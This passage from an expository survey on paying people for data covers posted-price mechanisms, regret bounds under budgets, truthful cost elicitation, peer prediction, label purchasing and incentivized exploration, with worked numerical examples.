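The average includes the hypotheses from rounds in which the company bought nothing, so a threshold that stays in place for 50 arrivals counts 50 times. This makes the average steadier than the last hypothesis, which might come right after a purchase with a large weight. In the example above, one record with a weight of 4 moved the threshold by 20 points.

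### Getting patients to state their true costs

The company calculates the weight from the cost a seller states, so false costs would bias the classifier. Suppose that patients with a cost of 0.04 sell the record in the table and then state a cost of 0.25. They would lose nothing by doing this, and the company would count each of them twice even though it had been certain to buy from them.

To give patients a reason to be honest, Abernethy and colleagues suggest using a trusted third party, such as the hospital that holds the records. The company sends the hospital its list of prices, and the patient tells the hospital their cost without knowing the price. If the price for that patient's record is at least the stated cost, the hospital passes the record and the cost to the company, which pays the posted price. The hospital can also confirm that the record is genuine.

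Lying now costs the patient money, as it does in Roth and Schoenebeck's survey. A patient with a cost of 0.25 and the record from the table gains 0.375 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25 on average by telling the truth. If they report a cost of 1, they sell only at a price of 1 and gain 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 on average. If they report 0.04, they always sell, sometimes for less than their cost, and gain 0.4375 − 0.25 = 0.1875 on average. The truth is strictly better than any other answer for patients whose cost is above the lowest price, 0.0625. Patients with lower costs could report any figure up to 0.0625 without changing their gain, but this doesn't matter because the company gives them all a weight of 1.

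Abernethy and colleagues also suggest a method without a third party. The patient first sends the company a cryptographic hash of their cost, a code that is easy to check against the cost but hard to reverse. In practice, the patient would have to add a secret random string before hashing. Otherwise, the company could find the cost by hashing every plausible amount. The company then posts its prices. A patient who accepts reveals the record and the cost, and the company checks the cost against the hash.

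This prevents patients from changing their stated cost after seeing the price. Overstating can lose them a sale if the company refuses to buy when the revealed cost is above the price. But the method as Abernethy and colleagues describe it does not penalise understating, although they conclude that telling the truth is strictly best. A patient with a cost of 0.25 could commit to a cost of zero, wait for the price, and turn down anything below 0.25. They would gain the same amount as an honest patient, and the company would give their record a weight of 1 instead of 2. To prevent this, patients who refuse would also have to reveal their committed cost, and anyone whose committed cost was at or below the price would have to sell or pay a penalty.

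## What a fixed budget can and cannot guarantee

The 2015 mechanism buys a record with value g and cost c with probability q = min(1, g/(κ√c)), and its regret bound depends on the sum of g²/q over all arrivals. Lowering κ reduces this sum, but the budget limits how small κ can be.

The size of the sum then depends on two averages. The monetary difficulty γ is the average of g√c over all T arrivals. The second, γ_max, is the average data value, which γ would equal if every cost were 1. Costs and data values are at most 1, so γ ≤ γ_max ≤ 1.

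### From the budget to a regret bound

If the company could pay each seller exactly their cost, it would spend g√c/κ per arrival on average and could set κ = Tγ/B. Each record would then add g²/q = κg√c to the sum, for a total of κTγ = T²γ²/B. Records that the company is certain to buy add g² instead, which is at most T for all of them together. The bound becomes

expected regret ≤ β/η + 2η(T + T²γ²/B).

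With the best learning rate, this is on the order of the square root of the bracket, which is the larger of Tγ/√B and √T. The regret cannot fall below the order of √T, because even a company that sees every record has regret of that order.

With posted prices, average spending per arrival rises to (g/κ)(2 − √c), or less for costs below the lowest price. The total is at most T(2γ_max − γ)/κ, so the company needs κ = T(2γ_max − γ)/B to be sure of staying within its budget. The sum is then κTγ, which is at most 2T²γγ_max/B, and regret is of order

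T√(γγ_max)/√B,

again with a floor of √T. (The paper's proof prints the learning rate as 1/M, where M is the bracket, but the result needs 1/√M.)

Abernethy and colleagues call the difference between the two rates a "price of strategic behavior". If people revealed their costs and accepted exactly that much in payment, the company could achieve the lower rate. If everyone's cost is 0.01, a company that pays exactly the cost spends 0.1g/κ per arrival, while one that posts prices spends 1.9g/κ, or 19 times as much. To stay within the same budget, the company that posts prices needs a κ 19 times larger, which makes its regret bound about 4.4 times larger.

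The company overpays because it has to allow for costs as high as 1. If it knew that nobody would ask for more than 0.01, it could cap its prices there and lose nothing.

When the records are independent draws from one population, dividing the regret by T gives a guarantee for the final classifier. Its expected loss on a new patient exceeds the best possible by at most order √(γγ_max)/√B, or 1/√T if that is larger. In classical learning theory, n records give an error of order 1/√n, so the budget here takes the place of the number of records.

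A much simpler method also does fairly well: the company could offer everyone a price of 1 until the money ran out. Everyone would accept, so there would be no selection bias, and B records would give an error of order 1/√B. The mechanism improves on this when monetary difficulty is low, as Waggoner points out, but its guarantee is no better when γ and γ_max are both close to 1. The simple method can't guarantee an error of order 1/√B when records can arrive in any order, because patients who come after the money runs out may be quite different from those who came before.

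### A million patients and a budget of 10,000

Suppose T = 1,000,000 agents arrive, the budget B is 10,000, and every cost and every data value equals 1. Then γ and γ_max are both 1, and regret is of order T/√B = 10,000, or 0.01 per arrival. The company can buy about 10,000 records, which is 1% of the total. If it saw all of them, its regret would be of order √T = 1,000, so seeing a hundred times as many records reduces regret only tenfold.

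These figures leave out constants. If the regularizer is half the squared distance from the starting hypothesis, and every hypothesis is within distance 1 of the starting one, then β is 1/2 and the full bound is 20,000.

Regret per arrival is of order 1/√B however many patients there are, as long as B is no larger than T. With ten million patients and the same budget, the company would see only 0.1% of the records and its regret per arrival would still be about 0.01. Abernethy and colleagues use the phrase "no data, no regret" for what happens when the budget grows with T but more slowly: both the share of records seen and the regret per arrival shrink towards zero.

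### When the useful records are cheap

The average cost alone doesn't determine γ, which also depends on who holds the valuable records. Keep the same T and B, and suppose that half the records have a value of 0.9 and half have a value of 0.1. Half the patients have a cost of 0.81 and half have a cost of 0.01. The average cost is 0.41 and γ_max is 0.5, however the costs and values are matched:

| Who holds the valuable records | γ | Regret if the company pays the cost | Regret if it pays posted prices |
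|---|---|---|---|
| People with high costs | 0.41 | 4,100 | 4,500 |
| Both groups equally | 0.25 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| People with low costs | 0.09 | 1,000 | 2,100 |

In the bottom row, Tγ/√B is 900, so the floor of 1,000 applies. The differences are smaller with posted prices because their rate depends on √γ.

The values in this example are fixed, but in the mechanism g depends on the current hypothesis, so γ depends on the learning algorithm and nobody can calculate it before the run. Abernethy and colleagues argue that for some smooth losses, γ approaches the value it would have if the company had used the best hypothesis throughout.

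Their proof assumes that the slope of the loss never changes by more than the loss itself does. This is false for a loss of x²/2, where moving x from 0 to 0.1 changes the slope by 0.1 but the loss by only 0.005. A weaker inequality with a square root still gives their conclusion when the records are independent draws.

### Why no company can do better than T/√B

Abernethy and colleagues prove the lower bound with two coins. One lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε, the other with probability 1/2 − ε. Each of the T agents holds one flip of the same coin. The company knows that every flip costs 1, but not which coin was flipped. Before each agent arrives, the company predicts heads or tails, and it loses 1 if it is wrong.

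The proof shows that a company with low regret must have identified the coin, and then that its budget can be too small for this:

1. Predicting the less likely side costs an extra 2ε on average. If regret is at most Tε/6, the company predicts that side at most T/12 times on average, so the chance that it does so for half the arrivals or more is at most 1/6. An observer could therefore identify the coin with probability at least 5/6, just by checking which side the company predicted more often.
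2. The company can learn from refusals as well as from purchases. If it offers 1 for heads and nothing for tails, a refusal means tails. But any offer that reveals the flip leads to a purchase with probability at least 1/2 − ε, which is more than 1/3 if ε is below 1/6. The company therefore sees at most 3B flips on average, and the chance that it sees more than 18B is at most 1/6.
3. Together, these steps would let the observer identify the coin from 18B flips with probability at least 2/3. That takes about 1/ε² flips, just as telling two options apart takes about 1/Δ² tries. If ε is a small enough multiple of 1/√B, 18B flips are too few. Regret must then be more than Tε/6, which is of order T/√B.

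For example, suppose ε is 0.0025, there are a million arrivals, and the budget is 10,000. By paying only for heads, the company can see about 20,000 flips. The majority of these flips points to the wrong coin about 24% of the time, and predicting the wrong side throughout leads to a regret of 5,000. Expected regret would therefore be about 1,200 even if the company saw all 20,000 flips before its first prediction.

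The extension to unequal costs adds useless records. The first (1 − γ)T agents hold free records on which both predictions lose 1, so they have a data value of zero and add no regret. The remaining γT agents hold coin flips that cost 1 and have a data value of 1. The average of g√c is then γ, as required, and regret on the coin flips is at least of order γT/√B. If instead all T records are coin flips that cost μ, the budget covers B/μ of them, and the lower bound is T√μ/√B.

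Similar bounds hold when the budget limits observations instead of money. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (2021) covers bandit problems in which each observed reward uses one unit of the budget. With A options, T rounds and a budget of B, regret is at least of order √A · T/√B. This lower bound holds even if the learner only has to stay within budget on average, and the paper's algorithms match it without ever exceeding the budget.

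These bounds describe the hardest sequences. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives lower bounds that shrink when the losses vary less over time. In simulations with 50,000 rounds and 225 candidate predictors, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that a learner that collected far fewer labels had slightly higher regret than one that collected them all. Its regret was much lower than the worst-case bound.

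### The gap for posted prices

If the company pays only the cost, the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor. With posted prices, the upper bound is T√(γγ_max)/√B but the lower bound is Tγ/√B. Abernethy and colleagues call closing this gap their most immediate open problem, and Waggoner still listed it as open in 2016. In the coin example with useless records, only the records with a cost of 1 have any value, so γ equals γ_max and the example can't help explain the gap.

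Later work on optimal data purchases by Chen and colleagues instead minimises the variance of an estimate. *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* (Chen and Zheng, 2018) does the same and also studies confidence intervals. Neither paper gives a regret bound.

However, a small change to the coin example closes the gap. Suppose three-quarters of the agents have a cost of 0 and hold flips of a fair coin. The other quarter have a cost of 1 and hold flips of a biased coin, and the company must find out which side that coin favors. If the company pays each agent only its cost, it gets the fair flips for free and can spend its whole budget on B biased flips.

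With posted prices, the company can't tell the groups apart in advance, because heads from one coin looks the same as heads from the other. It has to offer 1 to see a biased flip, and three-quarters of those offers go to people who would have sold for nothing, so a budget of B buys only about B/4 biased flips. Paying only for heads would at most roughly double that number.

In general, let s be the share of agents with a cost of 1. The company sees about sB biased flips, so it can't reliably detect a lean smaller than about 1/√(sB). Such a lean affects only a share s of arrivals, so predicting the wrong side adds about s/√(sB) = √s/√B of regret per arrival. Every flip has a data value of 1, so γ is s and γ_max is 1. Regret is therefore at least of order T√s/√B = T√(γγ_max)/√B, which matches the upper bound. Adding free, useless records extends the argument to smaller values of γ_max.

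With a million arrivals, a budget of 10,000 and s = 1/4, regret is of order 5,000 with posted prices and 2,500 if the company pays only the cost. A different price distribution could improve the constant or do better for particular kinds of costs, but it can't give a better rate for every sequence with the same γ and γ_max.

### What the company must know in advance

To choose κ and the learning rate, the company needs only rough estimates, within a constant factor of the truth. With less information the guarantee is weaker:

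| What the company can estimate | Order of regret, if above √T |
|---|---|
| γ and γ_max | T√(γγ_max)/√B |
| γ only | T√γ/√B |
| The average of √c | T√(average of √c)/√B |
| The average cost μ | Tμ^(1/4)/√B |

The last two rows work because γ is at most the average of √c, which in turn is at most √μ. (At one point Abernethy and colleagues write that μ itself is an upper bound on γ. If every cost is 0.25 and every data value is 1, μ is 0.25 but γ is 0.5.)

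A company that knows only the average cost gains little when most data are cheap. If the average cost falls from 1 to 1/16 but the highest possible cost stays at 1, the error bound with posted prices falls only by half. Waggoner writes that cutting the average cost to a quarter halves the bound, as quadrupling the budget does. This is true if the company pays only what the data cost, or if the highest possible cost also falls to a quarter. If the highest cost stays at 1, the bound falls by only about 29%.

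The company can also use its rate of spending to set κ. The best κ is the one at which the money runs out as the last patient leaves. Suppose the company has spent 2,000 of its 10,000 budget after the first 100,000 of a million arrivals. It has spent 0.02 per arrival, but the remaining 8,000 allows only about 0.0089. Spending is inversely proportional to κ when no purchase is certain, so the company should multiply κ by 2.25.

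This method uses actual payments, so it automatically accounts for the difference between prices and costs. But it doesn't set the learning rate, and it can go wrong if later patients have very different records or costs. The 2015 paper also leaves open whether a company can get the same regret guarantees with no advance knowledge.

Chen and Zheng show that a buyer who wants to estimate an average can start without knowing how costs are distributed. In their mechanism, the buyer asks each arriving person to state a cost, whether or not the buyer then purchases the data. The buyer sets the terms for the next person by treating the costs stated so far as the true distribution, and reserves more of the budget for early arrivals. The variance of the estimate is within a constant factor of what the best mechanism could achieve if the buyer knew the distribution.

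This result requires people to arrive in random order. The company in the 2015 model can't assume they will, and it learns nothing about the cost of anyone who refuses.

### A test on handwritten digits

Abernethy and colleagues tested the mechanism on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier had to separate 8s and 9s from 1s and 4s, with 8,503 training examples. The images were real, but the researchers made up the costs. They compared three ways of buying data, all with the same gradient descent algorithm and the same learning rate:

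- The baseline had no budget limit and bought every record.
- The naive mechanism offered everyone a price of 1 until its money ran out.
- Their own mechanism started with κ = 0 and adjusted it using an estimate of γ from the records it had bought.

In the first experiment, costs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and were unrelated to the digits. The largest budget, 2,000, was enough for the naive mechanism to buy about 24% of the records. Each result is an average over 4,000 trials.

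The second experiment used budgets of up to 350 and averaged results over 2,000 trials. A fifth of the records had a cost of 1 and the rest were free. In one version the expensive records were all 4s and 9s, which made γ larger, and in the other they were spread evenly over the digits. The choice of version made no difference to the naive mechanism or the baseline, which do not depend on costs. Waggoner describes the overall results as a "dramatic improvement" on the naive approach.

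The naive mechanism is a weak baseline, especially in the second experiment. With a budget of 350 it buys 350 records, although about 6,800 people would have given theirs away for free. When costs are unrelated to the digits, those free records would have no selection bias. A fairer baseline would offer random prices that ignore each record's content and use importance weighting. Without that comparison, the test can't show how much of the improvement comes from paying more for useful records and how much from not overpaying for cheap ones.

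The experiments don't test the regret guarantees directly either. The researchers adjusted κ during the run, and they measured the share of images misclassified, not the convex loss that the guarantees limit. Because the costs were simulated, the results also can't show whether real people would accept the prices or report their costs honestly.

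## Buying data after 2015: hard budgets, false data and label markets

The 2015 mechanism can overspend if it meets an unlucky run of high prices, and it relies on people being unable to invent records. Chen and Zheng's mechanism for estimating an average has the same two weaknesses. Other researchers have since worked on each weakness separately, in models that also differ from the 2015 one in other ways. None of their papers fixes both while keeping a regret bound like T/√B.

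### A budget the buyer can never exceed

*A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a buyer whose total payments must not exceed a budget B. Sellers arrive in random order. The buyer offers each one a price and sees only whether they accept, so it never learns their costs.

The buyer wants the most valuable set of sellers it can afford, and before making an offer it can work out how much each seller would add. An extra seller never lowers the value of the set. The value must also be submodular, meaning that a seller adds no more to a set than to any smaller set within it. Horel and colleagues' measure of information is submodular.

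Let OPT be the highest value the buyer could get with budget B if it knew every seller's cost and paid each seller exactly that cost. The competitive ratio is OPT divided by the average value the mechanism obtains, for the worst possible group of sellers. With a ratio of 10, the buyer gets at least a tenth of OPT on average for any group of sellers.

The buyer offers each seller the value they would add multiplied by B/t, where B is the budget and t is the buyer's current estimate of OPT. Suppose the budget is $1,000 and OPT is 500. If t is 500, the buyer pays $2 per unit of value. If t is 100, it pays $10 per unit and runs out of money after 100 units. If t is 5,000, it offers only $0.20 per unit, and most sellers may refuse.

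An estimate fixed in advance can be badly wrong. Suppose 1,024 sellers, each worth 1, all have the same cost, which could be B, B/2, B/4 and so on down to B/1,024. Each possibility is half as likely as the one before, except that the last two are equally likely. On average, a buyer using any fixed estimate then gets at most one seller, while a buyer who knew the cost would get six. The gap grows with the logarithm of the number of sellers.

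Charalampopoulos and colleagues therefore adjust t during the sale by testing whether it is too low. The buyer takes a random batch of sellers, offers them prices based on t, and checks whether the batch brings in at least about a nineteenth of its proportional share of t. For a batch of 1% of the sellers and an estimate of 10,000, the pass mark is about 5. A low estimate means generous prices and a low pass mark, so if t is at most a quarter of OPT, the batch will probably pass. A failure therefore suggests that t is too high. A pass is weaker evidence about t, but the buyer has at least bought something useful. To make the test more reliable, the buyer runs it on several batches and requires at least half of them to pass.

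To find a good estimate, the buyer first observes about a third of the sellers without making them offers, and notes the largest value of any single seller, v. With n sellers, OPT must lie between v and nv. The buyer tests widely spaced estimates to narrow this range, then repeatedly halves the list of remaining estimates. For the rest of the sale, it doubles t after every pass and halves it after every failure.

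This gives a constant competitive ratio for any number of sellers, settling a question open since 2012. But the constant is not practical. The main analysis assumes that OPT is at least ten million times v, and it counts only the value obtained when every stage succeeds, which is proven to happen with probability at least 1/20.

A constant ratio is also much weaker than a regret bound. A buyer who gets a tenth of OPT loses nine-tenths of it, however large the budget, while the 2015 mechanism's regret per arrival shrinks as the budget grows. The company in the 2015 model couldn't switch to these prices either, because it doesn't know a record's value before the patient arrives and it needs the sellers' costs for importance weighting.

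### Paying for honest data

A buyer who can't check a record directly can base payment on how it compares with other people's records, a method called peer prediction. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, use it to buy whole datasets on a fixed budget.

Suppose a town's water is equally likely to be contaminated or clean, and clinics A and B have each run one test that is right 80% of the time. The buyer has $200, so it can pay each clinic up to $100. A's test was positive, but A could report it as negative or submit it twice to look better informed.

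The buyer works out how likely B's result is in light of what A submitted, divides this by how likely it was beforehand, and takes the logarithm. If A submits one positive result, the chance of a positive from B rises from 0.5 to 0.68. A's score is then ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if B's result is positive, and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if it is negative. The buyer rescales the scores so that the lowest possible score earns $0 and the highest earns $100. If B is honest, A can expect the following:

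| What A submits | Payment if B's result is positive | Payment if B's result is negative | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its positive result | $90.04 | $26.09 | $69.58 |
| Its positive result, twice | $100.00 | $0.00 | $68.00 |
| Nothing | $63.95 | $63.95 | $63.95 |
| A false negative result | $26.09 | $90.04 | $46.55 |

Honest reporting earns the most on average because a logarithmic score is highest on average when the predicted probabilities are right. Submitting the result twice makes the buyer predict a positive from B with probability 0.76, which is too high.

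The incentive to run a test can also be weak. In the example, a clinic that submits nothing gets $63.95, so running a test earns it less than $6 extra. If the buyer refused to pay for empty submissions, a clinic with no data could invent a result and get $58.06 on average. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that people without data can make money this way, and that fake accounts would make the problem worse. Honest reporting is also a clinic's best choice only if the other clinic reports honestly. If both agreed to report a positive whatever they found, each would get $90.04.

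The rescaling requires a lowest and a highest possible score, which can be hard to find for some kinds of data. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that always lies between 0 and 1. The buyer picks one data point at random from the other sellers' data and uses a seller's submission to predict what fraction of the others' remaining points are no larger than that point. The seller's loss is the squared error of this prediction. For example, if the random point is a blood pressure of 140, the prediction is 60% and the true fraction is 70%, the loss is 0.01. With m sellers, each is paid B/m × (1 − loss), so this seller gets 99% of the maximum.

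This rule rewards honesty for any data distribution, provided the buyer can state a prior over distributions. A simpler version needs no prior but is only approximately truthful. Clinton and colleagues tested this version with a seller who had 500 real questions from a reading-comprehension dataset and added 500 fakes written by a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. The fakes raised the average loss from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Fake flower pictures from an image generator also raised the loss. Standard statistical tests detected these fakes too, but in a simulation with yes-or-no data, each test rewarded at least one kind of fabrication.

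The rule detects fabrication better than it punishes it. If the maximum payment is $100, the fake questions cost the seller 8 cents. The reward for effort is also small. Under the paper's bounds for continuous measurements, an honest seller with 100 data points could raise their average payment by at most 17 cents, no matter how much more data they collected. When data are costly to collect, the buyer needs larger payments that depend more heavily on the loss. Clinton and colleagues work out such payments for a separate market.

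Comparison also requires honest data from someone else. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that if nobody else submits real data, a seller does better by inventing data than by paying to collect it.

A buyer who already has some trustworthy data can keep them hidden and compare sellers' data against them. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) scores a dataset by how much it raises the predicted probability of a hidden validation set. The set is hidden because sellers who knew what was in it could drop any data that didn't match. Each seller's payment depends on how much their data improve the score when added to different groups of other sellers' data, so sellers whose data duplicate others' get less. This fixes a problem with the clinic example, where A and B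 always get the same payment even if one has much better data.

None of these rules accounts for the private costs of sharing data, which were central to the 2015 mechanism. A patient who would be paid $70 for an honest record will still refuse if they want $100 for it.

### Choosing which labels to buy

Often the buyer already has part of every record. An estate agent may know the size and location of each house in an area, but not what it sold for. In *How to Purchase Labels?*, Huang and Pinson (2025) study which of these missing values, or labels, to buy for a linear regression.

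They test two selection rules. The variance rule picks the house whose price the current model predicts least precisely. For a house with features x, the variance of the predicted price is proportional to xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X lists the features of the houses with known prices. The committee rule fits several models to random resamples of the known data and picks the house on which their predictions differ most.

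The researchers compared these rules with random buying and with buying the cheapest labels first, using house sales from New Taipei City. The buyer wanted to cut the variance of the regression coefficients by 20%. In one version it paid sellers their asking prices, and in the other it paid a fixed rate per unit of improvement:

| Selection rule | Labels bought | Cost at asking prices | Cost when paying for improvement |
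|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 11 | £4.56 | £10.56 |
| Committee | 10 | £3.89 | £10.08 |
| Random | 20 | £10.08 | £9.98 |
| Cheapest first | 30 | £7.96 | £10.31 |

At asking prices, the two rules cost 55% and 61% less than random buying. When the buyer pays for improvement, the rules save nothing, because the buyer gets about the same improvement at the same rate with every method. Over 50 random splits of the data, the variance rule's advantage per label over random buying was statistically significant, but the committee rule's was not.

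The researchers made up the asking prices, and set them lower for houses further from a metro station. Labels cost about £0.40 each under the two rules, compared with £0.50 for random buying. Remote houses are probably unusual and therefore informative, so some of the saving may come from the price formula.

A second test used hourly electricity consumption from two similar buildings, one as the buyer and one as the seller. Every label cost £30, and the budget of £1,200 bought 40. Random buying reduced the prediction error by 12.7%, compared with 11.1% for the variance rule and 11.4% for the committee rule. This contradicts the paper's claim that the two rules consistently outperform random buying. One possible reason is that labels from unusual hours don't help much in predicting ordinary ones.

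Huang and Pinson argue that sellers can't gain by overstating their asking price, because this makes a sale less likely. But a seller who would accept £0.40 for a label worth £1 to the buyer could ask for £0.80 and get it. Huang and Pinson say they do not aim to model strategic behaviour fully, and they give no regret bound. Like Horel and colleagues, they don't correct for selection bias.

*QueryMarket* (Huang and Pinson, 2026), a follow-up, considers labels that arrive one at a time and expire if the buyer passes. The buyer purchases a label only if the model is more uncertain about it than about most of the recent ones and the expected information is worth the asking price. Older data count for less, so the model can adapt when conditions change. In a solar power forecasting test, this method gave a better long-run balance between error and cost under both ways of paying.

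### Learning whom to buy from

Sellers who stay in the market can also manipulate it by influencing what the buyer learns. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) studies a platform that repeatedly buys a service, such as a cut in electricity use at busy times. Each producer states its cost once, at the start. In each round the platform picks at most one producer and sees only the value that producer delivers, which may depend on conditions such as the weather. Regret is the surplus (value minus cost) lost compared with the best choice in each round.

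Suppose producer A delivers a value of 0.9 at a cost of 0.3, and producer B delivers 0.7 at a cost of 0.4. If the platform knew both values, it would pick A and pay it 0.6, the highest cost at which A would still win. A's stated cost doesn't affect this payment, so A has no reason to lie.

If the platform has to learn the values, A can influence the data. Suppose B's first few jobs go badly and the platform estimates B's value at 0.5. A can win nearly every round by stating a very low cost, so the platform rarely tries B again and the estimate may stay too low. A's payment is then 0.9 − (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.8.

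The platform can prevent this by fixing its estimates after an initial learning phase. For the first M rounds, it picks producers without looking at their stated costs and pays each the highest possible cost. It then uses the fixed estimates to choose producers and set their payments. This mechanism, called explore-then-commit, is exactly truthful because a producer's stated cost affects neither the data behind the estimates nor the amount the producer is paid when chosen.

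The drawback is that the estimates never improve. Their error stays at about 1/√M, so regret is of order M + T/√M, ignoring logarithms and the number of producers and conditions. The best choice is M = T^(2/3), which gives the usual T^(2/3) regret of a fixed exploration schedule.

The alternative is to fix only the payments, after about √T rounds, and keep updating the estimates used to choose producers. If producers are honest, regret is then of order √T. But the payments and the choices use different estimates, so producers can gain by lying.

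For example, suppose one producer has a cost of 0.55, a true value of 0.5 and an early estimated value of 0.6. Under explore-then-commit, the platform keeps buying and paying 0.6, which wastes 0.05 of surplus per round but gives the producer no reason to lie. If the platform fixes only the payment, it eventually learns the true value and stops buying from an honest producer. If the producer had instead claimed a cost of 0.4, it would still win and would gain 0.05 per round.

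With √T rounds of early data, payments are off by about T^(−1/4), which limits what a producer can gain per round by lying. The proof also requires the best choice to be ahead of the next best by at least about T^(−3/8) under all conditions. Without constants and logarithms, the two mechanisms compare as follows, with figures for a million rounds in brackets:

| | Regret with honest producers | Most a producer can gain by lying, in total |
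|---|---|---|
| Fix choices and payments | T^(2/3) (10,000) | 0 |
| Fix payments only | √T (1,000) | T^(3/4) (about 32,000) |

Chen, Feng and Zhao prove that any mechanism that fixes its payments this way and has regret of order √T must leave a possible gain of order T^(3/4). A payment rule that safely used later data might do better, but they leave that problem open.

The √T figure assumes that producers report their costs honestly, which the second mechanism doesn't fully ensure. The researchers simulated three producers and searched for false costs that would be profitable to report, using more information than real producers would have. With 50,000 rounds, lying raised average regret from 370 to 805 (standard error 324), compared with 712 for explore-then-commit. With a million rounds, lying raised it only from 528 to 531, compared with 5,235 for explore-then-commit.

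## Paying people to try uncertain options, 2014 to 2025

The patients in the 2015 mechanism sell records they already have. A payment can also create data by getting someone to try an option they would otherwise pass over. For example, an online shop might discount a camera that has few reviews, hoping that someone will buy it and review it. The shop can work out from the reviews how large the discount has to be, but it is harder to decide how often to offer discounts and on which cameras.

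### What a given budget guarantees

*Incentivizing Exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) works out how much of the best possible result a principal can get for a given amount of money. In their model, the principal and the agents see all earlier results and hold the same Bayesian beliefs about every option. Each agent takes the option with the highest expected reward plus payment.

Later rewards count for less. A reward t rounds from now has a weight of δᵗ, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. One way to read δ is as the chance that another agent will arrive after the current one. (The paper writes the discount factor as γ, the letter used above for monetary difficulty.)

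Let OPT be the expected discounted reward if the principal could simply choose for everyone. Suppose the principal spends at most a share b of OPT and wants to be sure of obtaining at least a share ρ of it, whatever the options are. Frazier and colleagues proved that this is possible if

√b + √(1 − ρ) > √δ,

and impossible if the left side is smaller than the right. The best guarantee is therefore ρ = 1 − (√δ − √b)², for any b up to δ. With δ = 0.81, this gives:

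| Share of OPT spent | Share of OPT guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0.81 | 1 |

Spending the first 1% nearly doubles the reward the principal is guaranteed. Once it spends 25%, another dollar adds only about 80 cents to that guarantee.

To reach this frontier, the principal decides at random in each round whether to pay the agent. With probability p it offers nothing, and the agent takes whichever option looks best. Otherwise it pays the agent to take the next option in a long-term plan, which advances only in the rounds when the principal pays.

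If the best-looking option in some round has an expected reward of x and the planned option has an expected reward of y, the payment must be x − y. The principal makes this payment with probability 1 − p, so it spends (1 − p)(x − y) on average. The average reward is px + (1 − p)y, which equals y + p(x − y). In every round, then, the agents get on average what the plan would give them, plus p/(1 − p) for every dollar the principal spends.

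The plan runs slowly, because it stands still whenever the principal doesn't pay. Its later stages arrive later and count for less. Frazier and colleagues therefore use the plan that would be best for a less patient principal, with a discount factor of η = (1 − p)δ/(1 − pδ). They prove that the best result under a lower discount factor η is at least (1 − δ)²/(1 − η)² of the best result under δ. It follows that the slow plan is worth at least (1 − pδ) OPT, which gives

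reward ≥ (1 − pδ) OPT + p/(1 − p) × spending.

For δ = 0.81 and a budget of 25% of OPT, the right side is smallest at p = 4/9, where it is 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.84 of OPT. The principal chooses p for each problem so that it spends exactly its budget, and any p other than 4/9 gives a higher guarantee.

### A problem where the guarantee is exact

In the worst cases, called "diamonds in the rough", there is one safe option and an endless supply of untried ones. Almost all the untried options yield nothing, but a tiny fraction yield an enormous reward in every round.

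Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.81 and the safe option pays 0.19 per round, so that taking it forever is worth 0.19/(1 − 0.81) = 1. Let an untried option have an expected reward of 0.056 in the current round. An agent then needs a payment of 0.134 to give up the safe option. But if the untried option turns out to be good, all later agents can use it too, which raises the expected total value of a single try to 0.297. A principal who could give orders would have agents try a new option every round until one turned out to be good, a policy worth 0.297/0.19, or about 1.56.

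If the principal pays nothing, it gets 1, which is 64% of the optimum. Paying in every round would cost 0.70, or 45% of the optimum. A budget of 25% therefore covers five-ninths of the rounds, and the result is

4/9 × 1 + 5/9 × 1.56 = 1.31,

or 84% of the optimum. The timing of the payments can't improve on this, because every round looks the same until somebody finds a good option.

More patience doesn't help the principal in the worst case. As δ approaches 1, the guarantee for a budget of 25% falls to 75%, because there is always another option to try. A shop with a fixed number of cameras does better, since it eventually learns which one is best and can stop paying.

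### When a dollar is worth more to some people

A discount that persuades an amateur photographer to try an unknown camera may not persuade a professional. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) extends the 2014 model to allow for such differences. A dollar is worth w units of reward to an agent, and w varies from person to person. To get an agent to give up x − y in expected reward, the principal must pay (x − y)/w.

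The principal knows how w is distributed, and may also receive a signal about each agent, such as their past purchases. It again mixes paid and unpaid rounds, but now it decides how often to pay after each signal. Let λ be the value that the principal puts on a dollar. For each λ, the principal finds the smallest share of unpaid rounds, p*(λ), at which the extra reward from those rounds still covers λ times the payments. With a budget of b times OPT, it can then guarantee a share

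ρ = the minimum over λ of 1 − δp*(λ) + λb.

If w is 1 for everyone, p*(λ) is λ/(1 + λ), and the formula reduces to the 2014 frontier. The paper's introduction prints λ instead of the discount factor in the second term, but the theorem has the correct term. The paper also keeps λ below 1, although small budgets require larger values.

For δ = 0.81 and a budget of 25% of OPT, the formula gives the following:

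| What a dollar is worth to agents | Share of OPT guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 1 to everyone | 84% |
| 0.5 to everyone | 70% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1, and the principal knows only this | 72% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1, and the principal learns each agent's value | 77% |

The last three rows have the same average, so differences between agents help the principal. In the third row, the principal offers every agent the same amount, about 1.9 times the gap in expected reward, and slightly under half accept. In the fourth row, the principal pays only agents whose w is above about 0.48, and pays each of them just enough to accept. This lowers the average payment to about 1.4 times the gap.

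Han and colleagues prove that a more informative signal never lowers the guarantee. They also show that studying agents who value every dollar equally is enough. If extra dollars are worth less and less to an agent, the worst case is no worse than if every dollar were worth only what extra dollars eventually fall to.

As a result, the principal buys exploration from the people who value money most. If these are mostly poorer people, they will do most of the exploring, although by their own estimates the payment compensates them for it.

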